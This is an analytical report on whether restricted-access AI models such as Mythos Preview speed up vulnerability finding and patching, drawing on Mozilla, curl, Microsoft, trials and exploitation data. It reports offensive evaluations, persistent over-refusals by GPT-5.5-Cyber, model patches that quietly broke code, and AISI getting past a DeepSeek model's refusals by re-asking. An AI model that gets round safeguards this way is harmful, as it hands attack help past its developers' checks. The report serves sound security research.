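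Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, published in May, the company expected releases to "continue trending larger for some time". Anthropic quoted those words as a sign of progress but didn't quote Microsoft's explanation for the growth. Microsoft wrote that it was "not driven by any one model or any one change" and credited better automation, more outside researchers and wider use of AI, including its own scanning harness, which uses several models.

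Microsoft's monthly patch counts rose as forecast. The Record's *Microsoft's massive Patch Tuesday releases continue as AI reshapes bug discovery* gives 137 fixes for May, 206 for June, 622 for July and 419 for August. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports more than 1,400 for October and 1,093 for November. That brought the year's total above 5,100, about four times the previous annual record of around 1,250.

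Microsoft's explanation deserves some trust, because the company has also said when AI was not responsible. CRN's *Microsoft Discloses 'Monstrous' Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge* reported that when observers remarked on the size of the April release, Microsoft replied that it did "not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries" and mentioned one flaw credited to an Anthropic researcher using Claude. In May, Microsoft said it had not changed its criteria for deciding which flaws need a fix, so a lower threshold doesn't explain the growth up to then. But it has not published how many of the 5,100 came from Mythos Preview or any other restricted-release model.

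Oracle, which makes databases and business software, told customers that it has access to Mythos Preview and OpenAI's most capable models and is using them to find vulnerabilities faster. Anthropic wrote that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws "multiple times faster than before", but did not give a number.

On 28 May, Oracle began issuing smaller monthly releases of urgent security fixes for its on-premises products, in addition to its long-standing quarterly patches, according to its *Critical Patch Updates, Critical Security Patch Updates, Security Alerts and Bulletins* page. Outsiders can check this change, and it is better evidence of faster repair than a larger release would be, although Oracle could have made it without any AI.

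### Faster finding and faster fixing

The strongest claim about productivity came from Anthropic, which said in May that several Glasswing partners had told it they were finding bugs faster "by more than a factor of ten". Anthropic didn't name the partners or say which earlier period they had used for comparison.

A tenfold rise is plausible, since Mozilla made at least 14 times as many fixes in April as in a usual month of 2025. But the first months with a new tool are a poor guide to the long run, because the team is still clearing a backlog of old bugs. Two of the bugs Mozilla made public had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years. Once a team has worked through its old code, the rate at which it finds bugs should fall towards the rate at which its programmers introduce them. Microsoft's November total suggests that the largest companies are still far from that point.

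OpenAI's equivalent is a testimonial from Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps. Atkinson wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work "in under a day" that earlier models had left unsolved "after weeks of intermittent effort". This doesn't show how long a skilled person would have needed, and "intermittent" could mean a few attempts a week. Atkinson didn't describe the task, and a customer asked for a testimonial will naturally pick the most impressive example.

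Both claims are about research. If a team used to find and fix ten flaws a month, and a model helps it find 100 while it still fixes ten, its backlog grows by 90 a month. The large companies have limited this growth by fixing more flaws too. Microsoft's November release was about 11 times the size of a typical one a year earlier, and Palo Alto Networks' May release was more than five times its usual size.

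Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft all left out the most useful figure, the typical number of days between finding a flaw and releasing its patch. Monthly fix counts don't measure this, since a company can release 1,000 fixes a month and still take half a year over each one.

Cloudflare was sceptical that repair could speed up as much as discovery. It knew of more than one security team that now aims to install a patch within two hours of a CVE's publication. If proper testing takes a day, a team can meet that target only by skipping it, and Cloudflare warned that the resulting bugs "tend to be worse than the bugs you were trying to patch".

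### Mythos and curl

Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, estimates that the data-transfer tool runs in more than 20 billion places, including phones, cars and televisions. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg went through the approval process and signed a contract, but weeks passed without access. Someone who already had the model eventually scanned curl and sent him the report (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*), and he never used the model himself.

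The report arrived on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Curl's security team spent some hours on them and confirmed one, which it rated low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains.

The report also described about 20 bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" overall. So the model seems to have been good at finding mistakes in curl but much worse at identifying which ones were vulnerabilities. Five reported vulnerabilities are a small sample, but the OSS Scanner reports later showed the same pattern.

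Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He admitted that the comparison was a little unfair because the earlier tools had removed the easier bugs, and that Mythos might do better on other code. He thanked Anthropic for the scan and advised every project to use AI tools, because they are far better than traditional code analysers.

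Later findings support his view that one scan had not settled the matter. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, from a community effort that followed the Mythos report. At most one of these was the flaw Mythos had found. Unless the developers introduced the others after 6 May, the scan had missed up to 17.

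Curl's result is consistent with Mozilla's. Firefox is a much larger program, and Mozilla's engineers ran the model many times with a harness they had built for their own code, while curl received a single report from someone outside the project. These differences probably explain much of the gap between Mozilla's 271 and curl's one, and neither number is a good basis for predicting another project's result.

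### OSS Scanner's reports to curl

Curl opted in to OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for sending unreviewed reports to maintainers, and the curl team published its verdicts. On 9 November VulnCheck counted 34 published reports. The team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet decided on the other nine. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) has since covered 45 reports and lists five as confirmed, so the team evidently changed its mind about one of the six.

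| Verdict of curl's team | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 1 | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) described a real mistake in the code, close to the 94.2% true-positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard. But only five (11%) described something that curl's team considers a vulnerability. The dashboard's rate isn't directly comparable because it comes from other projects and from findings that security firms had reviewed. Still, the curl figures show that a true-positive rate can be much lower when reviewers count only vulnerabilities instead of all real bugs.

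Maintainers are better placed than an outside firm to answer the stricter question. Garrity listed what they have to decide: whether the flaw is real, whether it is only a bug, whether an attacker can reach it, whether someone has already found it, and whether it lies outside what the project promises to protect. An outside reviewer can reproduce a crash without knowing what the project promises, and the three false alarms in the Mythos report were of this kind.

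### The work of triage

Triage means deciding which reports are real and which are urgent. For each suspected vulnerability in curl, Stenberg checks the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the mistake entered the code, writes an advisory and discusses it all with the reporter and his colleagues. Most of that work is unnecessary if the report turns out to describe an ordinary bug, but someone still has to read it closely enough to determine that.

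Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. At one a day, the 45 OSS Scanner reports alone would equal about six weeks of reports. Most reports used to be worthless, and curl ended its bug bounty because of them. From around March 2026 they became long, detailed and mostly good, so the team could no longer dismiss them quickly. Stenberg described the pressure as unlike anything in curl's 30 years. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and he worried about his teammates.

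Stenberg's team does get the flaws fixed. It had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for its next release, a record for the project, with half the release cycle left. In October it brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix one "rather significant flaw", along with 21 less serious ones (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Stenberg has also tried to lighten the load. Since 26 October, curl has handled minor flaws in public, which presumably saves the team some private correspondence.

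Anthropic wrote in May that several maintainers were "severely capacity constrained" and that some had asked it to slow down its reports. According to its dashboard, Anthropic now considers a project's existing load and the severity of the findings when deciding whom to contact.

Some maintainers want more reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 findings that no human had checked, about 71% of all its reports, and wrote that it does this at maintainers' request. But it didn't say how many projects had asked, and a few large ones could account for most of the 1,129. Stenberg complains about the workload but welcomes the results, since "every reported problem implies a fixed issue".

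He thinks money would help if it paid for people. He asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so the project could hire more developers, but he didn't expect many to do so. Most of Anthropic's help for open source comes as credits for its own models. It gave $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organizations through Glasswing, compared with $35 million in credits from its later fund. Credits can pay for finding bugs and drafting patches, but a maintainer still has to read the results.

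### Patches written by models

Participants' accounts suggest that model-written patches are useful drafts that need checking. Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, and a few of them fixed the original bug "while quietly breaking something else the code depended on". The company noticed only after the patches had gone out. Stenberg wrote that AI tools can often suggest a patch for what they find, but it usually isn't a complete fix. One of the 45 OSS Scanner reports was wrong, and its suggested fix would have done harm if curl's team had accepted it.

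These reports are anecdotes without failure rates, but they are consistent with the test by Mierczuk and colleagues, in which only about a quarter of the models' patches for complex flaws removed the flaw without side effects. Cloudflare's experience is especially useful because its engineers know their own code and test it well. If bad patches got past them, a volunteer working alone would probably miss some too.

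Models may be more useful for checking patches than for writing them. Curl uses GitHub's Copilot and a tool from Augment Code to review proposed changes, alongside its human reviewers. Stenberg says the tools regularly find problems that the team then fixes, and that the code would be worse without them. Both tools are ordinary commercial products, so this benefit doesn't depend on verified access.

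### Who gets to report results

Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of the organizations in these accounts. Mozilla was working with Anthropic on Firefox before it tried Mythos Preview, and Cloudflare joined Glasswing by invitation. OpenAI gave SpecterOps early access as one of its "trusted customer partners". All three have skilled security staff, and Mozilla and Cloudflare write the software they scanned. A water utility mostly runs other companies' software, so it could not repeat Mozilla's result even with the same model. It would have to report what it found and wait for a patch.

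Mozilla's account shows that a well-staffed software maker can find and repair several hundred flaws in one release. Accounts like this are weak evidence of whether such results are typical, because members that found little have no reason to write one. Anthropic claimed that most of its first 50 or so partners had each found hundreds of severe flaws, which would make large results normal, but it published a total for only one of them, Cloudflare.

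Commercial interests also influence what participants publish. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the attacks they expect AI to make easier, so they gain if readers think the models are powerful. Stenberg has the opposite interest, because a scan that finds only one small flaw reflects well on curl, and he admits that he takes criticism of the project personally. His account is valuable mainly because it makes a disappointing result public. He has written about curl's security reports for years and would probably have described this one whatever it contained, but a maintainer without a blog might have fixed the flaw without writing about it.

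## Comparisons with a baseline: trials, public models and independent rediscovery

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview identified, but some of those fixes would probably have happened anyway. Without verified access, its engineers would still have had public models and fuzzers, and outsiders would still have sent in bug reports. Nobody can observe how many flaws would have been fixed this way, so researchers estimate this baseline from people who work without AI, from public models that search the same code, and from how often two finders find the same flaw.

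### Trials with and without AI

A randomized trial assigns a tool by chance, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. No published trial seems to have tested verified access this way, by giving some security staff approved access and others only the ordinary public model. The existing trials compare using AI with not using it, and most of them study handling alerts rather than finding vulnerabilities.

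Microsoft ran most of these trials on its own products. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) had outside participants do four tasks in Microsoft's security software, including summarizing an incident and analyzing a script. Those who had Security Copilot, an AI assistant, were faster and more accurate. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes the participants in one trial as 147 experienced security professionals. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reported a similar trial in which IT administrators with the assistant were 34.53% more accurate and took 29.79% less time.

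*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) studied real security teams instead. It measured how long 89 organizations took to resolve incidents before and after adopting Copilot, and compared the change with that at 88 similar organizations without it. The adopters were about 3% slower than this comparison predicted in the first month, 13% faster in the second and 30% faster in the third. Only the third result was statistically significant, and barely so. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 51%.

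The study was not randomized, and Bono and colleagues point out that an organization might buy Copilot in the same month that its security team gets a bigger budget. Organizations that expect to gain the most are the most likely to pay. The same problem would affect any comparison between Glasswing's members and other companies, because Anthropic chose the members for their importance and many of them already had excellent security teams.

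A later Microsoft trial shows where the gains can come from. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave each of 167 security analysts 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw them in random order. A second saw them sorted by an AI agent, with its verdicts and reasons. A third got the sorted emails without being told an AI was involved.

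With the agent, analysts identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from skipping the emails that the agent had classified as harmless, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations. Much of the gain follows from the small share of malicious emails in the original pool, 11 of 93. An analyst who skipped all the harmless ones would, at the same pace, see about 8.5 times as many malicious ones. The agent made no mistakes on this pool. When Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a larger share of malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

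Bono also planted wrong verdicts to test whether analysts would catch them. When the agent had marked a malicious email as safe, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without it. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of another assistant for checking alerts, found higher accuracy overall but also a few cases where the assistant's suggestion led to a worse decision. If engineers respond to code scans in the same way, a clean result could make them less careful. This could matter for a project like curl, where the Mythos scan may have missed up to 17 vulnerabilities.

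The trial closest to vulnerability research tested offensive hacking. RAND, a research organization, ran it for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), giving 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI and half without (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Most of the differences between results with and without AI were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder challenges either way. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background.

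The trial also provides rare evidence of how blocked requests affect users. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues concluded that this made them less efficient. Verified access should prevent much of this lost efficiency, but nobody has measured how much time it saves approved users.

The results were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two public models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A trial of Mythos Preview that took as long as RAND's would also have described an outdated model by the time its results appeared.

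Programmers have taken part in more careful trials, and the best known gives reason to doubt participants' own accounts. In 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, studied 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time.

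METR (2026) then repeated the experiment with newer tools and estimated that AI made ten returning developers 18% faster and 47 new ones 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without it. In a separate METR survey in May, the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. METR doubted the size of the reported gains, partly because its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

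Writing code for a familiar project is different from searching for vulnerabilities, so METR's percentages are weak evidence about Glasswing. But they are a reason to be cautious about the claim by some partners, reported to Anthropic, that they were finding bugs ten times faster. Those partners counted bugs, which is better than judging by feel, but they had no comparison group. A trial of verified access would also have METR's trouble with recruitment, because few security engineers would volunteer to go back to a model that refuses their requests.

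A useful trial could be small. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which freelance developers repair vulnerabilities with and without an AI model. By its power calculation, 60 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. OpenAI has thousands of approved defenders, far more than a trial of that size would need.

Researchers could also observe security staff at work. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a university's security operations centre, where they watched analysts, most of them students, triage alerts and built an AI companion for them to use on live tickets. The same method inside a Glasswing member would show how staff use the model, but not what they would have done without it.

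### Stronger models or fewer blocks

A security team that lost verified access today would normally switch to a public model, so public models are a more realistic baseline than no AI. Compared with that baseline, the programs offer stronger models and block fewer requests.

Most of the independent evidence on stronger models concerns attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, the public Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

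Some later results suggested a smaller gap and others a larger one. A newer version of Mythos Preview captured the network in six of ten attempts, according to AISI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Mythos Preview also captured a second network, which no other model had captured, in three of ten attempts.

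Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing's members was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Epoch AI thinks some people saw no difference between the two because they had looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

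These results are a poor guide to defence. Only one of Epoch AI's benchmarks explicitly tests defensive work, by asking models to write rules that detect an attack described in a threat report. AISI's networks also had no active defenders. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes defensive work by AISI, a two-week search for mistakes in its own cloud settings, but it is a case study rather than a comparison.

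The developers' own figures for each access tier measure the effect of blocking fewer requests. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none, with or without Daybreak Blue. The previous restricted-release model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and OpenAI wrote that security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. The test counts how often a model responds to a request and does not measure the quality of its answers.

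The restricted model has a much smaller lead on tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one benchmark, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity in another. Sol did better at a harder exploit benchmark under its standard limits, and at a test of discovery and report writing. Daybreak Red's main benefit therefore seems to be that it permits more requests.

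Anthropic's test supports the same conclusion. The Hacker News reported that Opus 5.5 finished as many simulated attack tasks with Red Team Access as it did with no safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, every tier of the Cyber Verification Program now offers the same models, including Mythos, with safeguards adjusted to the tier.

Without Red Team Access, Claude finished none of the tasks, but a defender whose request it refuses can try another model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rarely refuse. AISI tested one from the Chinese company DeepSeek and got past its occasional refusals by asking again a few times. The benefit of Red Team Access is therefore the difference between Claude with that access and the best other model that will do the work. That difference could still be large for a bank or government agency that won't use a Chinese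 model.

### How long the lead lasts

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it wrote that it wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". The program's contribution therefore depends on how soon such models become available and how much defenders fix before then.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Its main example, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made the same comparison. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus.

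If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether they can match a jump that large. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, and beat Anthropic's public model Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards with selected security partners, then published them. Epoch AI thinks the best models had already come close to the highest score possible on CyberGym, which makes the test a weak measure of the remaining gap.

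By 2 November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source findings that Anthropic had reported. If the lead had run out by then, most of those findings were still unpatched when it ended. Glasswing's members may have used the time much better on their own code, but they haven't published figures to show it.

### Public models on the same code

Attack benchmarks cannot show whether a restricted model finds more flaws. The best models had already exhausted every good benchmark for discovery that Epoch AI knew of, so it counted severe CVEs from 21 large organizations instead. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview could have caused the rise, but so could spending up to $100 million in credits on looking for flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

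Several companies therefore tried public models on the flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Their tests are the main evidence for Schneier's view that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, although he cited no data in his June post. The tests differ mostly in how much help the companies gave the model.

Stanislav Fort of AISLE, the company that found most of the recent OpenSSL flaws, gave the models the most help. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that small open-weight models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis when he gave them the code that contained the flaws. The results were still uneven. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* describes a test on a 1998 flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. One open model worked out the whole attack and essentially proposed the real patch,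 while another, which had done well on a FreeBSD flaw, called the code safe.

People cited Fort's result as evidence of more than it showed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody had shown that a cheap model could find the same flaws when told to search a large program. Choosing the right piece of code is a large part of the work, and the task is far easier when a model is told that the flaw is in one short function.

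In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave models less help. It pointed them at the whole file that contained each flaw and asked them to find vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 did best on the FreeBSD flaw, naming the right function in seven of eight attempts, but only after reporting something else. On another test, DeepSeek's model found the right function and part of the problem in all eight attempts, then concluded that the code was not vulnerable.

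A better workflow can make up for some of this. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a standard procedure that splits code into chunks for a model to review. The company tried it with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on five projects. According to The Decoder, Opus found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. AISLE then removed the hints about where to look altogether, and its *System Over Model* reports that its scanner searched whole codebases and detected the FreeBSD flaw with a very small model.

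Finding a flaw that is already public is weak evidence, because testers who know the correct answer can adjust their tools until they get it. Finding new flaws is stronger evidence. AISLE says FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of the new flaws its scanner found. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post by an independent researcher, also reports new flaws found with public Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1, and attributes the results more to the workflow than to the model.

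So public models could find at least some of the same flaws, and Schneier is right that discovery was never unique to Mythos. But his "just not true" goes too far, because none of these tests gave both kinds of model the same budget and tools on code with unknown flaws and then counted the false alarms. That count matters because a model that called every file vulnerable would find every flaw but be useless. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges better which flaws matter, both of which would help the maintainers who have to read the reports. Several of the testers also sell scanning tools that work with any model, so they gain if readers think the choice of model hardly matters.

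### Firefox 148 and Firefox 150

Anthropic presented Mozilla's totals, 22 fixes after the Opus 4.6 scan and 271 after the Mythos Preview scan, as a comparison between models. The second total is 12.3 times the first, but the harness was also new, and Mozilla probably searched more files and spent more on computing. If, for example, those other changes alone would have tripled the first total to 66, the new model would account for about a fourfold rise.

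The order of the scans had the opposite effect, because Opus had already found the easier flaws and Mythos Preview had a harder search. A fair test would also have to account for overlap. Opus 4.6 in the new harness might have found many of the 271 flaws, but Mozilla credited them to Mythos Preview because that was the model it ran.

Mozilla's figures for April allow a slightly better comparison because they cover the same month for all models. Mythos Preview led to roughly 308 fixes, including its share of the other bugs that Mozilla found itself, and the other models led to about 37. The figures still don't account for differences in effort, since Mozilla ran a dedicated search with Mythos Preview and hasn't said how much computing time the other models had.

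Mozilla could cheaply test how much of the gain came from the restricted model. It still has the source code from before the fixes, so it could run Opus 4.6 on it with the same harness and budget and count how many of the 271 flaws it finds. If Opus found 200, most of the gain would have come from the harness and the money, which any software maker can have without verified access. If it found 40, most would have come from the restricted model.

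### How often others find the same flaw

A public model may be able to find a flaw that nobody uses it to look for. Independent rediscovery shows what other finders found in practice. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,650 in November, but these aren't evidence of independent rediscovery because they are repeat reports by Anthropic's own models. They show only that Claude often finds the same flaws again.

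The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of independent rediscovery. They made up 9% of the 202 fixed entries in September. The share among all of Anthropic's findings is probably lower, since flaws that were already patched were certain to be among the fixed ones. Programmers may also have fixed some of the 18 by accident while rewriting the code for another reason.

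Public credits don't show most rediscovery because an advisory often names only whoever reported the flaw first. AISLE compared its FreeBSD advisories with Anthropic's around April 2026 and counted three for each company. Either company may also have found some of the other's three but reported them too late to be credited. The OpenSSL entry that credits both AISLE and Anthropic is a rare case of visible overlap.

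In November, Anthropic wrote that it was "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but gave no figure. Even before AI, estimates differed widely. In 2017, researchers at RAND studied a private collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of them within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws in browsers and other widely used software and estimated a yearly rediscovery rate of 15% to 20%. The difference is understandable, since many people look for flaws in popular browsers, and a collector of secret flaws prefers those that others are unlikely to find.

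### Estimating how many flaws remain

Overlap between finders can also be used to estimate how many flaws a program contains. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and the formula is

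N = n1 × n2 / m

where N is the total, n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number in both.

Suppose a team with a restricted model finds 100 flaws in a program, a team with a public model finds 80 in the same version, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400 flaws. Together the teams have found 160, so about 240 remain. The overlap also gives a baseline for the restricted model, because the team with the public model independently found 20 of the same 100 flaws. At most, the other 80 can be credited to the restricted model in this search, and a second run of the public model might find some of those too.

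The formula assumes that the finders are independent, so a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Real finders tend to notice the same easy flaws. For example, if a program has 100 easy flaws and 300 hard ones, and two teams each find 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each team finds 90. Both teams find about 36 of the same easy flaws and 3 of the same hard ones, so the estimate is 90 × 90 / 39, or about 208, roughly half the true total of 400. If the teams divided the code between them, they would find almost no flaws in common and the estimate would be far too high.

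AI models are especially unlikely to be independent of one another. Versions of Claude share much of their training, so the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger cannot support an estimate. Models from different companies should be more independent. Palo Alto Networks used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on its products and could count the overlap in their findings, but it has not published a figure.

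Both teams must also search the same version of the code. Mozilla repaired the 22 flaws in Firefox 148 before it scanned Firefox 150, so the two scans could not have found the same flaws and the formula doesn't apply.

### What rediscovery means for a program's benefit

A program contributes less when other defenders would have found the same flaws. If a Glasswing member reported a flaw in April that another researcher would have reported in June, the program only got it reported two months earlier. But a flaw that nobody else would ever find posed little danger, and publishing a patch may draw attention to it. A program prevents the most harm when it finds a flaw that an attacker was about to discover and no other defender was about to find.

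Suppose a program finds 1,000 flaws, which is the number its developer would announce. Without the program, over the following year, other defenders would have found 200 of them first, attackers would have found 50 first, and nobody would have found the other 750. The program saved some time on the 200 and may have prevented attacks through the 50.

Rediscovery also makes each repair more urgent, because the next finder may be an attacker. The table shows the chance that somebody else finds a flaw while it waits for a patch, assuming a constant daily chance. At a yearly rate of 20%, a flaw has an 80% chance of staying unfound for a year and a 94.6% chance (0.8 raised to the power 90/365) of staying unfound for 90 days. The last two columns apply these chances to a queue of 3,000 flaws. The two lower rows use guesses, not measurements, of how AI might change the rate.

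| Yearly rediscovery rate | Chance in 30 days | Chance in 90 days | Found by others in 30 days, out of 3,000 | Found by others in 90 days, out of 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% (RAND, 2017) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 14 | 43 |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, 2017, upper estimate) | 1.8% | 5.4% | 55 | 161 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 15.7% | 166 | 471 |
| 80% | 12.4% | 32.8% | 372 | 983 |

At the 2017 rediscovery rates, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days was a small risk. At a rate of 50% a year, someone else would find nearly one flaw in six before the 90-day deadline. Anthropic's 30-day deadline would cut that to about one in 18, but only for flaws that maintainers patch in time.

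## Exploitation and patching across the internet

If verified access makes defenders safer, the improvement should eventually appear in public data on attacks and patches. So far the data show attackers exploiting slightly more vulnerabilities than before and organizations taking longer to fix them. But the best figures on fixes end in October 2025, about three months before the first program began, so they can serve only as a baseline.

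### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that the company added 884 vulnerabilities to its known-exploited list in 2025. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months.

The number of published CVEs grew by 45% over the same period. As a result, the ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to new CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The number of exploited vulnerabilities still went up, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that attackers are doing less.

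The 1.4% figure implies that about 35,000 CVEs came out in the first half of the year. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 for the year. If both totals cover the same records, about 58,000 came out in the 19 weeks after June, and the daily rate more than doubled. Attackers have had little time to exploit those later flaws.

Counts of exploited vulnerabilities also vary by source. For the first half of 2026, the *Global Threat Intelligence Report* from Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, gives 239 for Flashpoint's own list and 82 for CISA's. Flashpoint also found that disclosures of all vulnerabilities had grown by only 8%. VulnCheck monitors attacks using canaries, which are real vulnerable machines that it exposes to attackers. It detected attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

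Changes in record-keeping account for some of the longer-term growth. Garrity links the rise since 2024 to three security firms that began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites. Content management systems such as WordPress made up a third of the new entries in early 2026. Scanning Firefox or Windows with a restricted-release model does not help secure a plugin maintained by one person.

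### How soon attacks begin

The median time from a CVE's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Garrity concludes that attackers are moving faster, but two of his other figures support that view less. The share of exploited flaws that attackers first used on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%, roughly its 2024 level. Attackers exploited about 200 newly published CVEs within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

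The median covers every flaw added to the list in the period, including old ones. If VulnCheck had learned of fewer attacks on old flaws, the median would have fallen even if attackers had not used new flaws any sooner.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response company Mandiant, put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. Both this figure and a median of 80 days after publication can be true, because the two firms track different flaws and a few very early attacks can pull a mean far down. For example, if attackers use three flaws 40 days before the patch, five days after it and 14 days after it, the mean is minus seven days but the median is plus five.

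Faster patching can't stop an attack that begins before the patch exists. Verified access could prevent such an attack only if a defender used it to find the flaw and get a fix installed before the attack began.

### How long organizations take to install patches

Verizon's annual breach report has the broadest public data on how organizations fix security flaws. Its 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and examines how more than 13,000 organizations handled the flaws on CISA's known-exploited list. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median organization had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11.

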